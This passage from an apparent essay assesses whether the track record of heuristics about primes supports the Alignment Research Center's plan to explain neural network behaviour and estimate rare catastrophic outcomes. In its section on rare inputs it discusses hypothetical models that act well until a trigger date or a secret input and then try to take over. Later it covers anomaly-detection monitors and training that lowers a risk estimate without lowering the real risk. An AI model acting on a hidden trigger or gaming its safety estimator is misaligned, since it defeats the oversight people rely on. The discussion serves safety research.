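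ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each small change that training makes to the weights, and ARC expects it to be much harder. One proposal is for the advice to describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights. The estimator could then treat the weights as typical products of that process. ARC doesn't think the proposal works quite as stated. For example, if a network begins by irreversibly scrambling its own weights, a short description of the weights might contain little information about the scrambled values that the rest of the network uses.

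It is easy to measure how often a large language model such as GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can yet predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, makes this point in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the model. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

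## What does the record in number theory imply for neural networks?

ARC's case for applying heuristic arguments to neural networks starts from mathematics and physics. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes experiments anyone could run on a computer, such as simulating billiard balls or checking how often random numbers are prime. The results are often surprising at first. The balls may gather on one side of the table, or a search method that should work 1% of the time may work 99% of the time. But in essentially every case, he writes, people have eventually understood the experiment well enough to predict its result from how it works. He thinks the only difference with neural networks is that they are far more complicated.

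Proofs are scarce in both number theory and the study of neural networks, partly because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of π as an example, since they look random but a proof seemed out of reach. It proposes assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out, and the record in number theory supports this fairly well. Number theorists treated the primes in much the same way, and once they had corrected for small primes, their formula for twin primes was extremely accurate. When such predictions failed, someone usually found the reason.

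The heuristic for twin primes was unusually easy to correct. One rule gives the correction factor for every prime, and the product of the first five factors is within 3% of its limit. Nobody knows of a similar ordering for the correlations in a trained network, and the list of corrections there might have to be as long as the list of weights.

### A conjecture without a reason

ARC also checked whether well-known theorems and conjectures have simple heuristic explanations. David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the team almost always found one. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture.

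The Hadamard conjecture states that, for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of +1s and −1s of that size in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Presuming independence suggests the opposite. There are 2^2304 tables with 48 rows and 48 columns, but each of the 1,128 pairs of rows has to agree in exactly 24 places. If we correct for parity and then treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of suitable tables is about 10⁻⁴². Yet a suitable table of size 48 exists, because an algebraic construction gives one of size n whenever n is a multiple of 4 and n − 1 is prime, and 47 is prime.

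That construction explains why the estimate fails for 48, but it doesn't cover every size. Matolcsi says that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, although ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found. One unexplained case doesn't refute the no-coincidence principle. But if ARC can respond to every such case this way, the principle is hard to test, and the fact that none of these cases has refuted it gives it little support.

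### Rare inputs

Heuristics about the primes work best for averages, whereas the safety of an AI system often depends on exceptions. In 2023, the podcast host Daniel Filan and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discussed an example in which an AI checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50, and then tries to take over. If its training covers only 40 days, no test during training will reveal the problem. ARC gives a harder example, a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Random sampling has a negligible chance of producing that input.

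Maier's intervals are rare, so averaging over starting points hides them. A network could also have rare inputs on which an estimate is wrong, even if the estimate is accurate on average. This is an inference by analogy, since Maier's theorem is not about networks. The errors on such inputs could be much larger than the 11% in Maier's case, because treating several rare conditions as independent when they are not can make an estimate far too low.

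ARC replies that it promises accuracy only on average over randomly chosen contexts. It can't promise accuracy in every context, because a context could contain any computer program, and no fixed piece of advice could explain every program. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC adds that a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question.

Maier's intervals fit this reply well. The product of all primes below 1,000 is enormous but takes only a few words to describe. A short argument about which numbers survive the sieve corrects the estimate for intervals that start just after multiples of this product. So Maier's theorem is a reason not to trust the default estimate everywhere, but it doesn't suggest that good advice is missing. However, someone has to provide the advice for a dangerous input before anyone has thought of that input.

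Xu's answer to the day-50 example avoids this difficulty. Any explanation of why the AI behaves well in training has to include that its date check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and a monitor could raise an alarm without working out what the AI is about to do. The same idea would have worked for the primes. The argument that small primes barely affect long intervals assumes that an interval covers many full cycles of remainders. Checking that assumption for a growing list of primes would have shown that it fails.

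But harmless changes can also break an explanation. Xu gives the example of an AI that has only seen dates before 2024 and then encounters one from that year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the approach of looking for such breaks mechanistic anomaly detection. In June 2026, ARC's Mike Winer wrote that he could not begin to explain how it would work, and that ARC had mostly set it aside.

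### Weights that training selects

Training selects weights because they give good results, whereas nobody chose the primes to make them look well behaved. Winer points out that the results training selects for may include ones that only look good to us, and he uses this difference to decide where sampling is acceptable. ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from samples, because natural data isn't chosen to mislead anyone (unless someone has tampered with it), but it isn't willing to learn about the network that way.

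Selection can make an estimator unreliable even if its errors are random. If the errors are normally distributed across random networks, and someone tries a million networks and keeps the one with the largest error, that error will be about five times the typical size. More generally, the largest of 2ᵏ independent errors is about √(1.4k) times the typical size, so its square grows in proportion to k. Because the squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of samples, compensating for the selection takes about k times as much computation.

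Weights that take k bits to write down have 2ᵏ possible values, and in the worst case k is the length of the whole list of weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that an estimator would take about 2ᵏ times as long if it had to verify its advice, and doubts that this is feasible. ARC therefore prefers to let the estimator use its advice without verifying it.

Number theory also has some selected objects, such as the polynomial n² + n + 41, which Euler noticed is prime for every n from 0 to 39. About 580 of its first 1,000 values are prime, compared with about 88 expected for typical numbers of their size. No prime below 41 divides any of the values, and Hardy and Littlewood's correction for this and for larger primes multiplies the estimate by 6.64, which gives about 584.

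The correction works because this polynomial is unusual in exactly the way the correction measures. A search for polynomials that make the *corrected* formula fail would be more like AI training. Swan's polynomials, which have no prime values even though no single prime divides all their values, show what such a search might find.

This matters because ARC wants to train networks until the estimated chance of a catastrophe is acceptably small. If the estimator doesn't account for some kind of correlation, this training could favour weights that lower the estimate without lowering the actual chance. ARC recognises that its estimator would have to stay accurate under such training. The record of heuristics about the primes is little evidence that it would, because the primes never change in response to a prediction.

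### Structure that nobody can read

A network's weights may also hide the reason for its behaviour. If indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, someone could use it to hide a network's structure from any efficient analysis of the finished weights.

The Alignment Research Center accepts this, so it wants to write the advice during training. If a network discovered a chemical fact unknown to humans and used it in a harmful plan, the estimator could then use the same fact to estimate the harm.

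This is a good answer to the objection about finished weights, but it requires access to the whole of training. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company only wanted to train an existing model further. He thinks ARC's position is that the plan could fail in that case, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

Another difficulty is that a complete record of how structure arose can be available for decades before anyone uses it to improve an estimate. For the primes, the sieve of Eratosthenes provides such a record, since it shows exactly which primes cross out which numbers. Everything special about Maier's intervals comes from that process, yet 49 years passed between Cramér's paper and Maier's theorem.

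Winer describes a similar problem with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning method and a random seed are enough to reproduce the program's weights exactly, so they are in a sense a complete description of the weights. But using that description means repeating the training. He suggests that the advice could consist of a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. He calls this part of ARC's plan half-baked, which seems fair.

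### Do logic and statistics belong together?

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, doubted that the twin-prime argument was evidence for a general theory. The argument combines logic, in the theorems about remainders, with statistics, in the presumption of independence, and Vaintrob thought this combination was coincidental. Similarly, DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that doesn't mean there is a single theory of chemistry and information based on DNA.

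Vaintrob partly changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A circuit might output 0 on all of its million possible inputs for different reasons. If it outputs 1 only when it finds a counterexample to some theorem, the reason is a proof of that theorem. If it outputs 1 only when a scrambling step produces 100 zeros, the reason is statistical, since the chance of this happening on any of the inputs is about 10⁻²⁴. A general account of why circuits behave in surprising ways would have to cover both cases and circuits that combine them. Vaintrob now considers this a real research problem, though he expects the most ambitious versions to run into obstacles from cryptography and Gödel's theorem. He still thinks the twin-prime example is largely a distraction.

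That last judgement seems too harsh. In many of the successful corrections in number theory, a theorem determined what the probability calculation had to allow for, as parity did for consecutive numbers and quadratic reciprocity did for Artin's density. This happened too often to be an accident. But people chose those theorems, and a badly chosen one can make the calculation worthless, as the trick with even numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 shows. The record is good evidence that experts can combine logic and statistics in one subject at a time, but much weaker evidence that a single formal language could do so for every subject.

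A critic in the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* thought independence was worth studying but saw no strong evidence that a theory of neural networks should be built on it. The critic compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive physics from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The critic also asked which independence assumption would describe how a network recognises the random texture of a cat's fur, and said that ARC had no guess.

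The ARC researcher who replied was comfortable defending a search for mathematical explanations of networks, but conceded that ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas about what those explanations should look like. This makes ARC's position easier to defend. It also makes the primes less relevant, because the record in number theory supports the presumption of independence, not mathematical explanations in general.

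### Which facts need an explanation?

Every fact about the primes follows from their definition, but an explanation of a neural network has to take some facts as given. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did. The text did so because of American political history, which an explanation of the network can't derive. Matolcsi's biggest worry, which doesn't arise for the primes, is that an estimator allowed to take such facts as given might also take as given that "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to". It would then explain nothing that matters for safety.

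Trying to explain every fact would cause a different problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that looked for the best explanation of these facts might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory before it got to any signs of deception. When Matolcsi left ARC, he knew of no good plan for deciding what to explain first.

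ARC answered in 2026 that its plan had changed. It now wants to explain everything that a network computes and to take only facts about the input data as given. The value of a queen in chess would therefore need an explanation, since it follows from the rules and the players' programs. The advice would describe all the structure that training had produced, rather than a selection of details to explain, and the estimator would work out the remaining details as far as its computing budget allowed.

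ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data that account for the network's performance. A network needs few parameters to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would exclude it.

This is a strong reply to the worry about good behaviour, because it replaces a judgement about what matters with a measure of complexity. However, it assumes that everything a network computes has an explanation about as long as its weights, which is close to what the no-coincidence principle was supposed to justify. ARC also hasn't tested the method on real data. In an earlier exchange, an ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

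### Finding explanations in time

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had identified the search for explanations as the likely main technical risk and said there was no simple argument for why it should be feasible. Christiano has since offered an argument from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training neural networks now finds much more complicated patterns automatically, so a similar automatic search might also explain them. He calls this a bold hypothesis.

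The history of number theory gives this hypothesis only modest support. The size of Chebyshev's bias went unexplained for 141 years, and Artin's mistake lasted 30. These delays don't measure effort, since few people worked on each problem and some of the necessary theory didn't exist yet. But they give little reason to think that explaining a pattern takes about as much work as noticing it. In ARC's favour, training a large network is so expensive that an equal budget for explaining it would far exceed what number theorists had.

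Number theorists could also check their corrections against exact counts. ARC can do something similar for common behaviour by running the network many times. It can't do this for events too rare to sample, which is where it most needs the estimates.

Other researchers have moved away from the goal of understanding networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes this change in Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar one at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against ARC's plan, because Lindsey's main reason is that present-day safety work has become more urgent, and because ARC's explanations only have to be usable by a program, not readable by people.

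Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's full plan succeeds at about 0%, which is why he left. But he would be impressed by a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different tasks. ARC has a collection of such networks, called AlgZoo, with tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of the networks has only 432 weights. In 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.
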